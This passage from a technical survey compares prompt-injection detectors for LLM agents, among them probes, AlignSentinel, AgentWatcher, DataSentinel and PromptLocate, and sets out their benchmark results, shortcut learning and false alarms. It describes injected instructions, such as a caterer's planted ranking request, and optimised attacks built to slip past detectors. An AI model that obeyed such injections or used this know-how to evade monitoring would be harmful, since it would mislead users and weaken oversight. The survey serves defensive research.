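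Gupta and Tembey explain the pattern by distinguishing whether a model recognises an injection from whether the injection influences its answer. The model may easily recognise a blatant injection and therefore reject it, while a subtle one may affect the answer without being recognised as an attack. Attention Tracker comes closest to measuring influence, because a model that follows an injected instruction has to use the text that contains it.

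The exposure probe doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Like PIShield, it learned from labels that mark only the presence of an injection, yet it was better on successful attacks. The two probes were trained on different data, which may explain the difference. The successful and failed attacks also differ in wording, so a signal may respond to the wording rather than to obedience. This is a particular concern for Gemma, where strengthened attacks that share an added passage make up 41% of the successes, compared with 7% on Qwen. The exposure probe's advantage on successful attacks was also much larger on Gemma, at 0.24 compared with 0.06 on Qwen. Attention Tracker's advantage was about 0.25 on both models, so the added passage probably doesn't explain it.

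The test also covers only two medium-sized models and one input layout, and the researchers had to adapt several of the methods. PIShield, for instance, normally reads the external text without the user's task. The results are therefore better evidence that performance on the two kinds of detection can differ than that any one detector is best. Gupta and Tembey also set no thresholds, so the table doesn't show how many attacks each signal would catch at a false positive rate of 1%.

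### Present or obeyed

The right response to an email can depend on which event a probe detects. If the assistant would have ignored the caterer's sentence, blocking the email keeps the prices from the party organiser without protecting her from anything. If the assistant is about to obey, even a faint signal is worth acting on.

TaskTracker's results are ambiguous about whether the detector responds only to the presence of injected instructions. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that injected tasks moved the model's hidden states about equally far whether or not the model carried them out, so the detector seems to register that a task is present. They saw this as an advantage, since detecting an injection is easier than predicting whether it will succeed. But in another experiment, a model summarised chat conversations full of other people's instructions. Its hidden states moved an average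 distance of 1.15 under a mild prompt, but only 0.54, about the same as for clean text, when the prompt strongly ordered it to ignore those instructions. The signal therefore depends partly on how the model has been told to treat the text.

Models often fail to act on what their hidden states contain. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the exposure probe had flagged it. In 47% of them, the model's written reasoning acknowledged the risk, but the model did nothing defensive. In another 31%, the reasoning didn't mention the risk. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found a related gap. A probe could distinguish instructions from data at a point in the computation where directly editing the hidden states did not yet strongly affect the model's choice of tool.

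*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector around this distinction. For every attention head in the model, the detector computes the share of attention that goes to the developer's instructions, then gives these shares to two probes. An existence probe predicts whether the text contains an injection, and a breach probe predicts whether the model will follow it. The system refuses an input only if both predictions are positive. *BASIS* also defines a new error rate, the share of injections ignored by the model that a defence still blocks. A detector that finds and blocks every injection would have a rate of 100%, even though it would get a perfect score on ordinary tests.

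According to Gupta and Tembey's summary of results, the existence probe had an AUROC of 1.000, but only 0.707 when they used its score to predict which attacks would succeed. The breach probe reached 0.953 on that task. Attack success seems harder to predict for agents. On Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues' probes reached 0.959 to 0.976 for exposure, but probes trained on attack success reached only 0.825 to 0.891. An agent may reason at length before acting, and the same injection can succeed in one run and fail in the next, so the outcome may not be settled when the probe reads the hidden state.

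Detecting whether a text contains an injection is still useful, even when the model wouldn't obey it. Anyone who builds a test knows which texts contain an injection, but has to judge each response to label whether the model obeyed. A detector that predicts obedience also lets a working attack through if it wrongly predicts that the model will resist. And a security team can learn from an ignored injection that someone is attacking.

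Dong and colleagues use a presence signal without blocking anything. When the exposure probe's score passes 0.5, the system starts the model's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injections, and does so again for the next three turns. On difficult AgentDojo settings, attack success fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. The larger model's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 92.4% to 89.7%, compared with 82.4% when the system added the passage at every turn. As with the warnings in Anthropic's coding agent, the agent keeps the retrieved text after a false alarm.

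### What else separates injected texts from harmless ones

A probe may learn shortcuts, as text classifiers do, instead of learning to detect injections. Fomin's probes did worse on datasets that he had left out of their training. When the training data included Enron emails, all of them harmless, the probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of other Enron emails. When he left Enron out, it wrongly flagged 17%. A company that installed such a probe would also be using it on mail that was not in the training data.

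Probes on different models also failed on different datasets. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of its attacks, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks and harmless texts, so datasets that contain only one class explain only part of the problem. As one remedy, Fomin removed the directions in the hidden states that best identify a dataset. Detection improved by 21 points on one attack collection but fell by 34 points on InjecAgent. This suggests that the model's representations of a text's source and its danger partly overlap, so removing one damages the other.

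The probe caught 67% of indirect injections from unfamiliar datasets, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 37%. But the probe also flagged 6.8% of harmless texts, compared with 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2.

Testing on held-out datasets reveals only the shortcuts that differ between datasets. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested a probe on a model that operates websites from screenshots. The probe distinguished screenshots with a malicious banner from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But it scored just as high when the banner contained gibberish in the same font and position, and could not tell malicious banners from gibberish ones (0.489). It was somewhat better at telling malicious banners from ones with harmless commands (0.718), so the meaning of the words may have had some influence. These last two figures are very uncertain because the test had only 20 malicious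 banners.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports a similar problem in agents. In the usual AgentDojo test, the harmless examples are other moments in the same attacked runs, so they differ from the injected ones in timing and length as well as content. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and length reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

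This weakens Dong and colleagues' answer to the objection. They argued that their probes relied less on shortcuts as the training set grew, because the gap between training data and unfamiliar tasks narrowed. But if injections appear at typical moments in both training and test data, a probe that relies on timing will do well on both.

Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with three kinds of harmless case at the same point in the same task. A clean twin omits the injection, a look-alike puts the attack's formatting around a harmless notice, and a harmless instruction asks a human reader to do something, such as bring a laptop to a workshop. The researchers tested a probe trained by Dong and colleagues' method, then one whose training data also included clean twins, look-alikes and attacks without special formatting. The table gives the median share of cases that each probe flagged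 across six models at the default threshold. Familiar applications are those in the training data.

| Test case | Usual training, familiar | Matched training, familiar | Usual training, new | Matched training, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

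The usual probe flagged most of the harmless cases. It still usually ranked attacks above their clean twins, with an AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications, so it had learned something about injections too. Matched training removed most of the false alarms. Part of the improvement came from fitting the classifier differently, which alone reduced the share of clean twins flagged in familiar applications from 80% to 59%.

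In new applications, the matched probe missed 42% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold. A threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs from the training applications did better, catching 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. False alarms on harmless instructions remain a serious problem for an email assistant, since even the matched probe flagged a third of such instructions in familiar applications.

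A controlled test therefore needs harmless texts that match the injected ones in position, length and formatting, along with ordinary instructions meant for people. It should report how well a classifier performs using only position and length, and set the threshold on normal traffic from an application the probe has never seen. Gupta and Tembey's retest only partly meets these requirements. All its inputs share one layout, but the harmless texts are different documents from the injected ones, so topic and vocabulary could still help a detector.

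### Access to the guarded model

These detectors suit companies that run the guarded model themselves. Kale and Vishwanath note that Anthropic, for example, uses probes on tool outputs in many of its products. Attention weights can be awkward to get even for these companies, because fast implementations of attention don't return them. Gupta and Tembey had to run Attention Tracker with slower software for this reason.

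A company that rents a closed model can have a smaller open model read the same text and run the probe on the smaller model's hidden states. Zou and colleagues suggest this for PIShield. Dong and colleagues tried it by giving Qwen3-8B recorded runs from other agents, and a probe on Qwen3-8B did about as well as probes on those agents' own models. However, such a probe can show only that the text contains an injection, not whether the closed model will follow it, because the smaller model may resist an instruction that the closed model follows.

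An operator who can't access the model's hidden states can still check the agent's actions for signs that it followed an injected instruction. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trained a small model to label each step in a log of the agent's tool calls as harmless, the point where an injection entered, hijacked, or an injection that the agent resisted. On synthetic logs, the model flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent had resisted an attack, and it found the exact entry point in 98.7% of successful attacks. But because it detects a hijacking from the agent's actions, the agent may already have sent the email or made the payment by then.

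## AlignSentinel and detectors that compare an instruction with the user's task

Ordinary documents contain many instructions, such as the steps of a recipe or a colleague's request for a reply, and an agent often has to follow them to do its job. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 agent tasks that each depend on at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a message on a checkout page saying to log in first.

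With GPT-4o as the guarded model and no attacks in the data, the agent completed 53% of these tasks. Adding PIGuard reduced this to 10%, and adding ProtectAI's detector reduced it to zero. Besides the helpful instructions, HTML markup may also have contributed, because AgentDyn returns web pages as HTML and markup alone can trigger both detectors. Prompt Guard 2 did not reduce task completion in this test. But when the data contained attacks, it reduced completion from 56% to 21%, because discarding a flagged output also discarded information the agent needed.

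### One sentence in two documents

*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* gives the example of "Delete all previous output". This is a normal step in the manual for a disk utility, but in a news article that an assistant retrieves to answer a question, it is probably an attempt to interfere with the assistant. A detector that receives only the sentence will classify it the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong about one of them.

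In this example, the rest of the document resolves the ambiguity, but sometimes even the whole document isn't enough. Suppose a colleague's email asks the reader to forward an invoice to the accounts department. An agent told to deal with the email should forward the invoice, but an agent asked only to summarize it should not. The email is the same in both cases, so a detector can distinguish them only if it also has the user's request as input. Commands quoted in a tutorial are a different problem, because nobody is supposed to follow them.

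### AlignSentinel's three classes

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies a text by its relation to the instruction that defines the task, which for retrieved text is the user's request. A text is misaligned if it contains an instruction that tries to override the task, and aligned if it contains an instruction consistent with the task. The third class, non-instruction, covers texts that neither support nor contradict the task. Only misaligned texts should raise an alarm. For example, if a writing assistant calls a grammar checker and the tool returns advice to simplify complex sentences, the output is aligned.

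The definitions leave some common cases unclear. If the party organiser asks what a caterer charges and the email also says to reply by Friday, that request neither helps nor hinders the task. It seems to belong in the third class, even though it is an instruction. The caterer's planted sentence is harder to place. The assistant can put the firm first and still list every price, so the sentence doesn't obviously override the task, but it does change the answer in a way the user didn't ask for.

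### Attention between the text and the request

AlignSentinel measures how much attention each token of the retrieved text gives to each token of the user's request. For every pair of tokens, it collects one attention weight from each head in each layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a pair of tokens *i* and *j* produces a vector *z*ᵢⱼ of 1,024 numbers. A text of 500 tokens and a request of 20 produce 10,000 such vectors. Jia and colleagues observed that misaligned texts tend to give the request less attention than the other two kinds do.

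The detector has to reduce all these vectors to one decision. The simpler version, Avg-first, averages them and passes the result to a small neural network, which outputs a probability for each class. The other version, Enc-first, passes each vector through part of the network before averaging. Averaging first can hide a few unusual pairs. Suppose one head gives two pairs the weights 0.1 and 0.9 in one text, and 0.5 and 0.5 in another. Both averages are 0.5. But if the network first converts each weight to the amount by which it exceeds 0.8, the averages become 0.05 and 0, so the detector can distinguish the two texts.

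Both versions use every attention head, while Attention Tracker uses only a few.

### Results in eight domains

No existing benchmark had enough aligned instructions, so Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write a new benchmark. It covers eight domains, such as coding, shopping and teaching, with ten imaginary agents in each. Every agent has about 400 tool outputs, of which 200 contain misaligned instructions, 100 contain aligned ones and 100 contain none. The benchmark also includes direct injections, in which a user tries to get around the developer's rules. In each domain, the researchers trained the detector on eight agents and tested it on the other two.

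The table gives error rates averaged over the eight domains, with Qwen3-8B as the guarded model. The text classifier is a DeBERTa model trained on the same data.

| Detector | Tool outputs: false alarms | Tool outputs: attacks missed | User prompts: false alarms | User prompts: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignSentinel (either version) | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Text classifier | 1% | 5% | 13% | 17% |
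| Attention Tracker | 9% | 15% | 1% | 80% |
| TaskTracker, retrained | 20% | 24% | 18% | 27% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0% | 89% | 0% | 98% |

Jia and colleagues describe the detectors in these comparisons as treating every instruction as an attack, but that isn't true of all of them. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the harmless tool outputs. The text classifier and TaskTracker were trained on data that labeled aligned instructions as harmless.

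The text classifier's results also raise doubts about the benchmark. The classifier read only the tool output, not the user's request, yet its error rates on tool outputs rounded to zero at two decimal places in four of the eight domains. In those domains, a detector evidently doesn't need to compare the instruction with the task. The published examples suggest that misaligned outputs are recognizable without the request. When a user asks for discount coupons, the aligned output advises trying them at checkout, while the misaligned one proposes a resale scam. Some misaligned outputs contain only the injection. Pairing the same text with two different requests, as in the example of the invoice email, would be a much better test.

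The results on user prompts are stronger evidence that AlignSentinel compares the two texts. These prompts may repeat one of the developer's rules or reverse it, for example by allowing the infinite loops that a coding assistant is supposed to avoid. The text classifier made many errors on them, and AlignSentinel made almost none. The attention features seem to matter more than the third class. When Jia and colleagues trained Avg-first with only two classes, false alarms on tool outputs rose from about 0.5% to 1.3%, which is still low.

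AlignSentinel did less well on OpenPromptInjection, an outside benchmark. The harmless texts there contain no instructions, yet Avg-first wrongly flagged 3% to 15% of them, depending on the guarded model, and Enc-first wrongly flagged 0% to 6%. The researchers also optimised injections against both the detector and the guarded model for 50 steps. Avg-first then missed 5% to 8% of the injections, up from zero, but the injections became less than half as effective on the guarded model. Fifty steps is a small number, so an attacker who ran more might do better.

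### AgentWatcher's excerpts and rules

A language model can also directly compare the suspect text with the user's request if it receives both, as the two judges in Liu's comparison did. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) also gives its judge the action that the agent is about to take and a list of written rules.

AgentWatcher first looks for the text that led to the action. A language model reads the request, everything the agent has retrieved and the proposed action. For each retrieved token *i*, the system computes *a*(*i*), the average attention that the tokens of the action give it across all heads and layers. It then scores every stretch of ten tokens:

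*S*(*i*) = (*a*(*i*) + *a*(*i* + 1) + … + *a*(*i* + 9)) / 10.

The system takes the stretch with the highest score, along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it. It repeats this until it has three excerpts that don't overlap, up to 630 tokens in total. Cutting the text into fixed blocks would be simpler but could split an injection between two blocks.

The judge, a model with 4 billion parameters, receives the excerpts, a one-sentence summary of the user's task, the proposed action and the rules. It writes a brief explanation, answers yes or no and, if yes, copies out the injected instruction. Wang and colleagues trained it on 20,000 examples and rewarded it for copying the right passage and for recognising harmless texts.

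Ten rules describe what counts as an injection. They cover attempts to divert the system from its task, requests for secrets or money, changes to the form or content of the answer, extra tasks, unrelated questions, links to outside sources and text made to look like a system message. The rules for agents also exempt instructions that the task requires or that come from a source the user named. For instance, if the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, instructions in that email don't count as an injection.

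This last exception keeps the agent useful, but it can also let injected instructions through. If the party organiser asks which caterers have written to her, the rule about changing the answer probably covers the planted sentence. If she asks the assistant to read that particular caterer's email, the judge should accept the sentence under the exception. A user who names a source wants its contents, but she doesn't necessarily trust it to direct her assistant.

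Wang and colleagues report rates of attack success and task completion rather than TPR and FPR. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 22% to 1%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 73% to 71%. Attack success fell from 24% to 4% on InjecAgent's basic attacks, and from 86% to 6% when a model summarised long government reports. Selecting excerpts did not change attack success on AgentDojo, but it lowered attack success on long code files from 10% to 3%.

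On AgentDyn, the agent still completed 48% of tasks, and none of the attacks succeeded. This is a good result, because most other defences tested on AgentDyn either let attacks through or stop the agent from working. However, one of the exceptions, about other people's personal details, was used only for AgentDyn, so the rules were partly fitted to the test.

Even with that exception, the judge raised false alarms. In one task, the user wanted to buy a set of pencils, and her mailbox contained a message from Alice, who asked her to buy a light bulb and supplied a username and password to pay for it. The benchmark treats the message as harmless, but the judge flagged it. The judge's reasoning was sensible, since Alice was asking for an unrelated purchase with someone else's account. The agent had no reason to buy the bulb, but it could still buy the pencils. Wang and colleagues conclude that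 such cases may be impossible to settle without knowing how far to trust the sender.

The judge also reads the attacker's words, so an attacker can write for the judge as well as for the guarded model.

### The same sentence in 120 pairs of passages

The detector nokast-secureRAG is a much smaller model, with half a billion parameters. It reads the user's question together with a retrieved passage, writes a short explanation and labels the pair safe, suspicious or malicious. A 35-billion-parameter model generated 5,233 labeled pairs of questions and passages, and a larger model from another family labeled them again without seeing the first labels. The two models agreed on 95% of the pairs, and nokast-secureRAG was trained on those examples.

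Its developer also built a test around sentences like the one about deleting output. It has 120 pairs of passages, and both passages in a pair contain the same sentence. In one passage the sentence is legitimate documentation, and in the other it is an attempt to hijack the assistant. A pair counts as correct only if the detector labels both passages correctly.

| Detector | Passages labeled correctly | Pairs labeled correctly |
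|---|---|---|
| nokast-secureRAG | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 76.7% | 54.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 48.8% | 26.7% |
| Keyword filter | 58.8% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 54.2% | 9.2% |

Labeling each passage at random would get both right in 25% of pairs. The keyword filter and Prompt Guard 1 did worse because they tend to give both passages the same label, which guarantees an error.

The test is good evidence that the surrounding text matters, but weaker evidence that the user's question does. Only nokast-secureRAG received the question, but every detector received the whole passage, and ProtectAI v2 got more than half the pairs right from the passage alone. On the main test of 659 examples, removing the question lowered nokast-secureRAG's TPR only from 99.4% to 98.7% and raised its FPR only from 2.6% to 3.8%. The developer didn't repeat this experiment on the pairs, so some of nokast-secureRAG's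 21-point lead over ProtectAI v2 may come from training on passages by the same generator.

The correct answers are also open to dispute. In roughly half the pairs, the second labeling model's answers differed from at least one of the intended labels. The developer kept those pairs in the test, reasoning that the way a pair is constructed determines its correct labels. A detector could therefore lose credit for a pair that two much larger models label differently.

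### The cost of a judgment for every text

AgentWatcher takes 8.2 seconds per check on a data-center GPU. Tasks in AgentDyn average about seven steps, so checking every step would add nearly a minute to the average task. nokast-secureRAG takes 0.3 to 0.4 seconds and spends most of that time writing its explanation. It is still much slower than PIGuard.

Wang and colleagues recommend running AgentWatcher only before risky actions, such as running a shell command or using a password. This makes sense for an agent that spends most of its time reading files. But it would not protect the party organiser. Writing a list of caterers isn't risky by that standard, so AgentWatcher would never check the email.

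A small classifier can take the user's request into account without calling a language model for each text. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, score each sentence separately using an embedding model, written φ here. For a sentence *s* in a text, the classifier receives φ(*s*) and the difference

φ(request + text) − φ(request + text without *s*).

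The difference measures how much the sentence changes the meaning of the whole text, which is similar to TaskTracker's approach. One more price in the caterer's email should barely change the meaning of a text that is already about prices. A request about how to rank the firms might change it more. The system then deletes only the sentences it flags, so the user would keep the prices.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, this detector reduced attack success from 59.6% to zero, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there were no attacks from 65.8% to 57.6%. The training data imitates examples from AgentDojo, so AgentDyn is a fairer test. On AgentDyn, attack success fell from 50% to 3.5%, and task completion fell from 46.7% to 36.7%. Total running time was between 0.91 and 1.05 times that of an agent with no defence. The method can only keep or delete whole sentences, so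 when a useful sentence contains an injected instruction, it must either leave the instruction in or delete the useful information too.

Liu and colleagues also ran PIGuard on AgentDojo, where it reduced the share of tasks completed from 65.8% to 44.5%. When Wang and colleagues tested it with the same underlying model, the share fell only from 73% to 71%. The two teams must have set up the detector or the tasks quite differently, so small differences between defences tested in separate studies mean little.

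### Requests that leave the task open

All these designs assume that the user's request defines the task well enough for a comparison. People usually state a goal and leave the agent to find out the details. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with 89 tasks for agents that work in a command line. They removed necessary information from each request and put it somewhere the agent would normally look, next to an instruction unrelated to the task.

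In one task, the user wants to recover data from a damaged database. The agent finds a note that explains what is wrong with the file and how many records it should contain. The note also contains an instruction to save the version of the operating system's kernel. The user's request mentions neither the details about the file nor the kernel version, so a judge needs some knowledge of databases to see that only the file details are relevant.

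Mavali and colleagues tried six defences, four of which use a language model to judge or clean the retrieved text. With GPT-5.4 mini as the agent, a defence called SIC reduced the share of runs in which the agent followed the irrelevant instruction from 65% to 3%. But SIC also removed useful information, so the share of tasks completed fell from 36% to 1%. Blocking these harmless instructions was not worth that loss, although blocking real attacks might be.

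Task Shield, which has the guarded model judge whether an instruction serves the user's goal, did much better with GPT-5.4 mini. The agent followed 7% of the irrelevant instructions and completed 33% of the tasks. The advantage disappeared with MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen-3.6, probably because those models were worse judges of relevance.

Some models can make the distinction without any added defence. On tasks it could solve when given the full request, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 77% of the time after finding the missing information, and it ignored 94% of the irrelevant instructions it saw. GPT-5.5 used the missing information 85% of the time but ignored only 27% of the irrelevant instructions. If an agent runs on Opus 4.7, a much weaker judge could easily make it less useful by removing information the agent would have used correctly.

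## DataSentinel and the test instruction with a known answer

Known-answer detection gives a separate language model, the detection model, a trivial task with a known answer, adds the suspect text, and checks whether the model still does the task. Unlike methods that compare the text with the user's request, it doesn't use the request, so the request doesn't have to be specific.

### Whether the key comes back

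The detector tells a language model to repeat a secret key, usually seven random characters, and ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the model's output, the detector flags the text. Yohei Nakajima briefly suggested the idea in a social media post in 2022, and *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) developed it into a defined method.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, give a clean example, a sentence from a film review about two misfits, and an injected version of it. The detection model answers the clean text with the key, so the text passes. The injected version adds a request to say whether a comment about another film is positive or negative. The model answers "negative" without the key, so the detector flags the text.

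The added request is polite and harmless, and it wouldn't count as an attack under Prompt Guard 2's narrow definition. The test catches it because the request diverted the detection model from its test instruction, just as an injection must divert the guarded model from its task. In principle, a tutorial that quotes a command should pass, as long as the detection model treats the command as part of the text. The test also needs only the model's output, so it works with a rented model whose hidden states can't be read.

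However, the test raises a false alarm if the detection model fails to return the key for some other reason, and it misses an injection if the model resists it. In the 2023 tests with GPT-4, known-answer detection missed between 0% and 12% of the strongest handwritten attacks, depending on the task. It flagged no harmless texts in six of the seven tasks and 7% in the other. But it missed up to 86% of some less forceful attacks, and many of those attacks still worked when GPT-4 was the guarded model.

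### Training a model to be easily diverted

DataSentinel is a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned to return the key unless a text contains an injection. Developers usually want a model to resist injections, but Liu and colleagues wanted their detection model to be easily diverted so that it would miss fewer of them. An attacker may look for a text that diverts the guarded model but not the detection model, so the training includes a simulated attacker with this aim.

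The training measures how far the detection model *g* is from returning the key *k*:

ℓ(*k*, *g*(test + text)) = −Σ ln *p*(*k*ᵢ).

Here "test" is the instruction to repeat the key, and *p*(*k*ᵢ) is the probability that *g* assigns to the key's *i*th token after the test instruction, the text and the earlier tokens of the key. For a three-token key, the loss is 0.32 if each token has a probability of 0.9 and 6.9 if each has a probability of 0.1. The loss should be low for a harmless text *c* and high for an injected text *x*.

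The simulated attacker wants a low loss on *x*, so that the key comes back. It also wants the guarded model *f*, which is working on the user's task, to produce the attacker's chosen answer *y*. The loss ℓ(*y*, *f*(task + *x*)) measures how far *f* is from doing so. The full objective combines the two sides:

min over *g* of { mean of max over *x* of [ −ℓ(*k*, *g*(test + *x*)) − α ℓ(*y*, *f*(task + *x*)) ] + β × mean of ℓ(*k*, *g*(test + *c*)) }.

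The part in square brackets is the attacker's score, and "max over *x*" means the attacker chooses the injected text with the highest score. The first mean covers all pairs of a user's task and an injected request, and the second covers all the harmless texts. "Min over *g*" means the developer then adjusts the detection model's weights, while keeping the guarded model fixed, to make the whole expression as small as possible. This makes the detection model less likely to return the key on the attacker's texts and more likely to return it on harmless ones.

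The number α sets how much the attacker's score depends on diverting the guarded model, and β sets how heavily the training penalises false alarms. Liu and colleagues set both to 1. If α were zero, the attacker could get a high score with a text that does not divert the guarded model, and the detection model would learn to flag harmless texts.

### Three rounds of attack and correction

Nobody can solve this problem exactly, so the training alternates between the two sides. The data consists of 500 short news texts from the summarisation dataset Gigaword, each with an instruction to summarise it in ten words or fewer. In each round, the program picks one of these tasks as the injected request and uses the other 499 as the user's tasks.

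Each training round starts with the simulated attacker's turn. Optimising 499 injected texts separately would take too long, so the program runs a ten-step search for one short string to place between the news text and the injected request in every case. The detection model then gets 500 small updates, each based on two injected and two harmless texts. Training takes three rounds, or about three hours on one older graphics card, at a rental cost of 90 cents.

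### Error rates on seven language tasks

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven tasks, such as spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation, using each as both the user's task and the injected one. The test had 35,700 injected texts and 700 harmless ones. DataSentinel missed at most 7% of injections for any combination of attack and tasks, and none in most combinations.

The table compares DataSentinel with other detectors on injections that a program optimised to mislead the protected model, but not to evade the detectors. The figures are averages over the seven tasks.

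| Detector | Harmless texts flagged | Injections missed |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Known-answer detection with ordinary Mistral-7B | 7% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B fine-tuned as a classifier | 72% | 34% |
| The same classifier, trained against a simulated attacker | 53% | 29% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 87% | 0% |

The two fine-tuned classifiers are weak baselines. The ordinary one was trained on only 1,000 texts, all based on the same news dataset, so it may have learned little that applies to text messages or film reviews. But DataSentinel was trained on equally narrow material and did well on the other kinds of text, probably because a classifier has to learn what injections look like, while DataSentinel starts from a model that already tends to follow instructions.

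Liu and colleagues also tested whether the simulated attacker was necessary. They fine-tuned another detection model without it, using only simple injections. They then tried three attacks designed to get past known-answer detection, two handwritten and one optimised separately against each version. The optimised attack was built with full access to both models but without the secret key. The injected request was always to judge the sentiment of a text.

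| Detection model | Harmless texts flagged | Handwritten attacks missed | Optimised attacks missed, six other tasks | Optimised attacks missed, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Mistral-7B | 7% | 9% | 33% | 93% |
| Fine-tuned without the simulated attacker | 1% | 19% | 28% | 96% |
| DataSentinel | 0.1% | 0% | 2% | 87% |

Fine-tuning without the simulated attacker reduced false alarms but hardly helped against adaptive attacks, and it made the handwritten ones harder to catch. Nearly all the improvement against adaptive attacks came from adding the simulated attacker. The version without it had trained for twice as many steps, so too little training doesn't explain the difference.

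The optimised attack ran for only 50 steps, and an attacker who ran it for longer might do better. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) concludes that known-answer detection has a structural weakness that fine-tuning and adversarial training do not easily fix.

### One text has to affect two models differently

To get past DataSentinel, an attacker needs a text that diverts the guarded model but not the detection model. This would be impossible if both models always reacted to a text in the same way, and it becomes easier as their reactions diverge.

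A model's behaviour while repeating a key is an imperfect guide to its behaviour on a real task, even when the same model does both. Liu and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to resist injections, one with StruQ and one with SecAlign. They used each as both the detection model and the guarded model, changing only the instruction that came with the text. As detection models, they missed 99% and 95% of the optimised injections respectively, as expected of models that resist being diverted. When they served as guarded models, they still carried out the attacker's request for 5% and 4% of the missed injections, and their performance on the user's task fell from 0.65 to 0.45 with StruQ and from 0.70 to 0.50 with SecAlign.

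Using different models for detection and for the guarded task could widen the gap. Liu and colleagues found little sign of this when they trained DataSentinel with Llama 3 8B as the guarded model, as it missed at most 1% of injections optimised for four other models. However, all four were open models of roughly the same generation, and the injections were not designed to get past DataSentinel. A current guarded model may follow complicated requests that the detection model, Mistral-7B, doesn't understand, and such requests may not divert Mistral-7B from its test instruction.

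The 87% miss rate on the sentiment task shows that detection can fail when the injected request is close to the user's own. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether a book review is positive. An attacker can change the answer by adding a complaint about the plot, without any instruction. The detection model then has no injected instruction to follow, so it returns the key. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that many other defences also fail in this situation, because the attack is disinformation.

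The caterer's request to be put first on any list is an instruction, but it is also close to the user's task, and the test doesn't ask for a list. The detection model might repeat the key because it has no list to reorder.

### Harmless texts that make the model lose the key

DataSentinel's low false alarm rate was measured on 700 mostly short texts, such as news items, film comments and text messages, few of which would have contained instructions. The detector is trained to be easily diverted, so it might well respond to a colleague's ordinary request and raise a false alarm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag harmless instructions in other settings, and suggest giving it more context.

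DataSentinel can raise false alarms on long texts that contain no injected instruction. In *WebSentinel*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran it on the text of whole web pages. It flagged between 95.5% and 100% of the clean pages in four of their five collections. In the fifth, it flagged 28.5% of the clean pages and 28.5% of the same pages after an attack that altered only their pixels, so its flags did not distinguish attacked pages from clean ones. A text detector can't be expected to notice altered pixels, but it should not have flagged the clean pages. Two of the researchers had also worked on DataSentinel, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

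Checking individual parts of a page, such as forms and comments, reduced the false alarms, but DataSentinel still flagged over 80% of clean pages in three collections. It was trained only on short news texts, which may be why it misclassifies web pages.

Speed is less of a problem. A check takes about 1.6 seconds on the researchers' older graphics card, while the guarded model takes 15.3 seconds to do its task. Replacing Mistral-7B with a one-billion-parameter model cut the check to 0.7 seconds, which is still far slower than PIGuard, and raised the average miss rate only to about 1%.

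### PromptLocate's search for the injected passage

A flag from DataSentinel applies to the whole text, so it doesn't show which part to delete. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* noted in 2023 that the field had no method for recovering the clean data. PromptLocate is designed to find the injected passage so that the system can delete it and use the rest.

It first splits each sentence wherever two neighbouring words have very different meanings, as measured by the cosine similarity of their vectors. It splits within sentences because an injection may begin in the middle of one. When Jia and colleagues inserted injections at random positions, 72% of the segments with injected words contained nothing else, compared with 55% when they split the text only into sentences.

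PromptLocate then uses DataSentinel to search the segments. Suppose the caterer's email has eight segments and the planted request is in the fifth. PromptLocate checks the first four segments, and they pass. It then checks the first six and then the first five, and DataSentinel flags both, so the fifth segment must contain the request. PromptLocate removes that segment and repeats the search until the remaining text passes. Halving the range each time keeps the number of checks low, but it works only if DataSentinel continues to flag the text as PromptLocate adds more harmless segments.

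Checking each segment separately would be much less reliable. DataSentinel missed 81% of injected segments when it received them alone, and additional training on fragments only lowered this to 63%. Checking segments together with the preceding text gives the detection model more evidence. This helps most when an attacker splits an injection across several passages. Jia and colleagues tested this by spreading an injection over three product reviews and mixing them with seven genuine ones. The retrained DataSentinel, checking each review separately, missed 32% of the injected reviews and flagged 44% of the genuine ones. PromptLocate's search missed 2% and flagged 1%.

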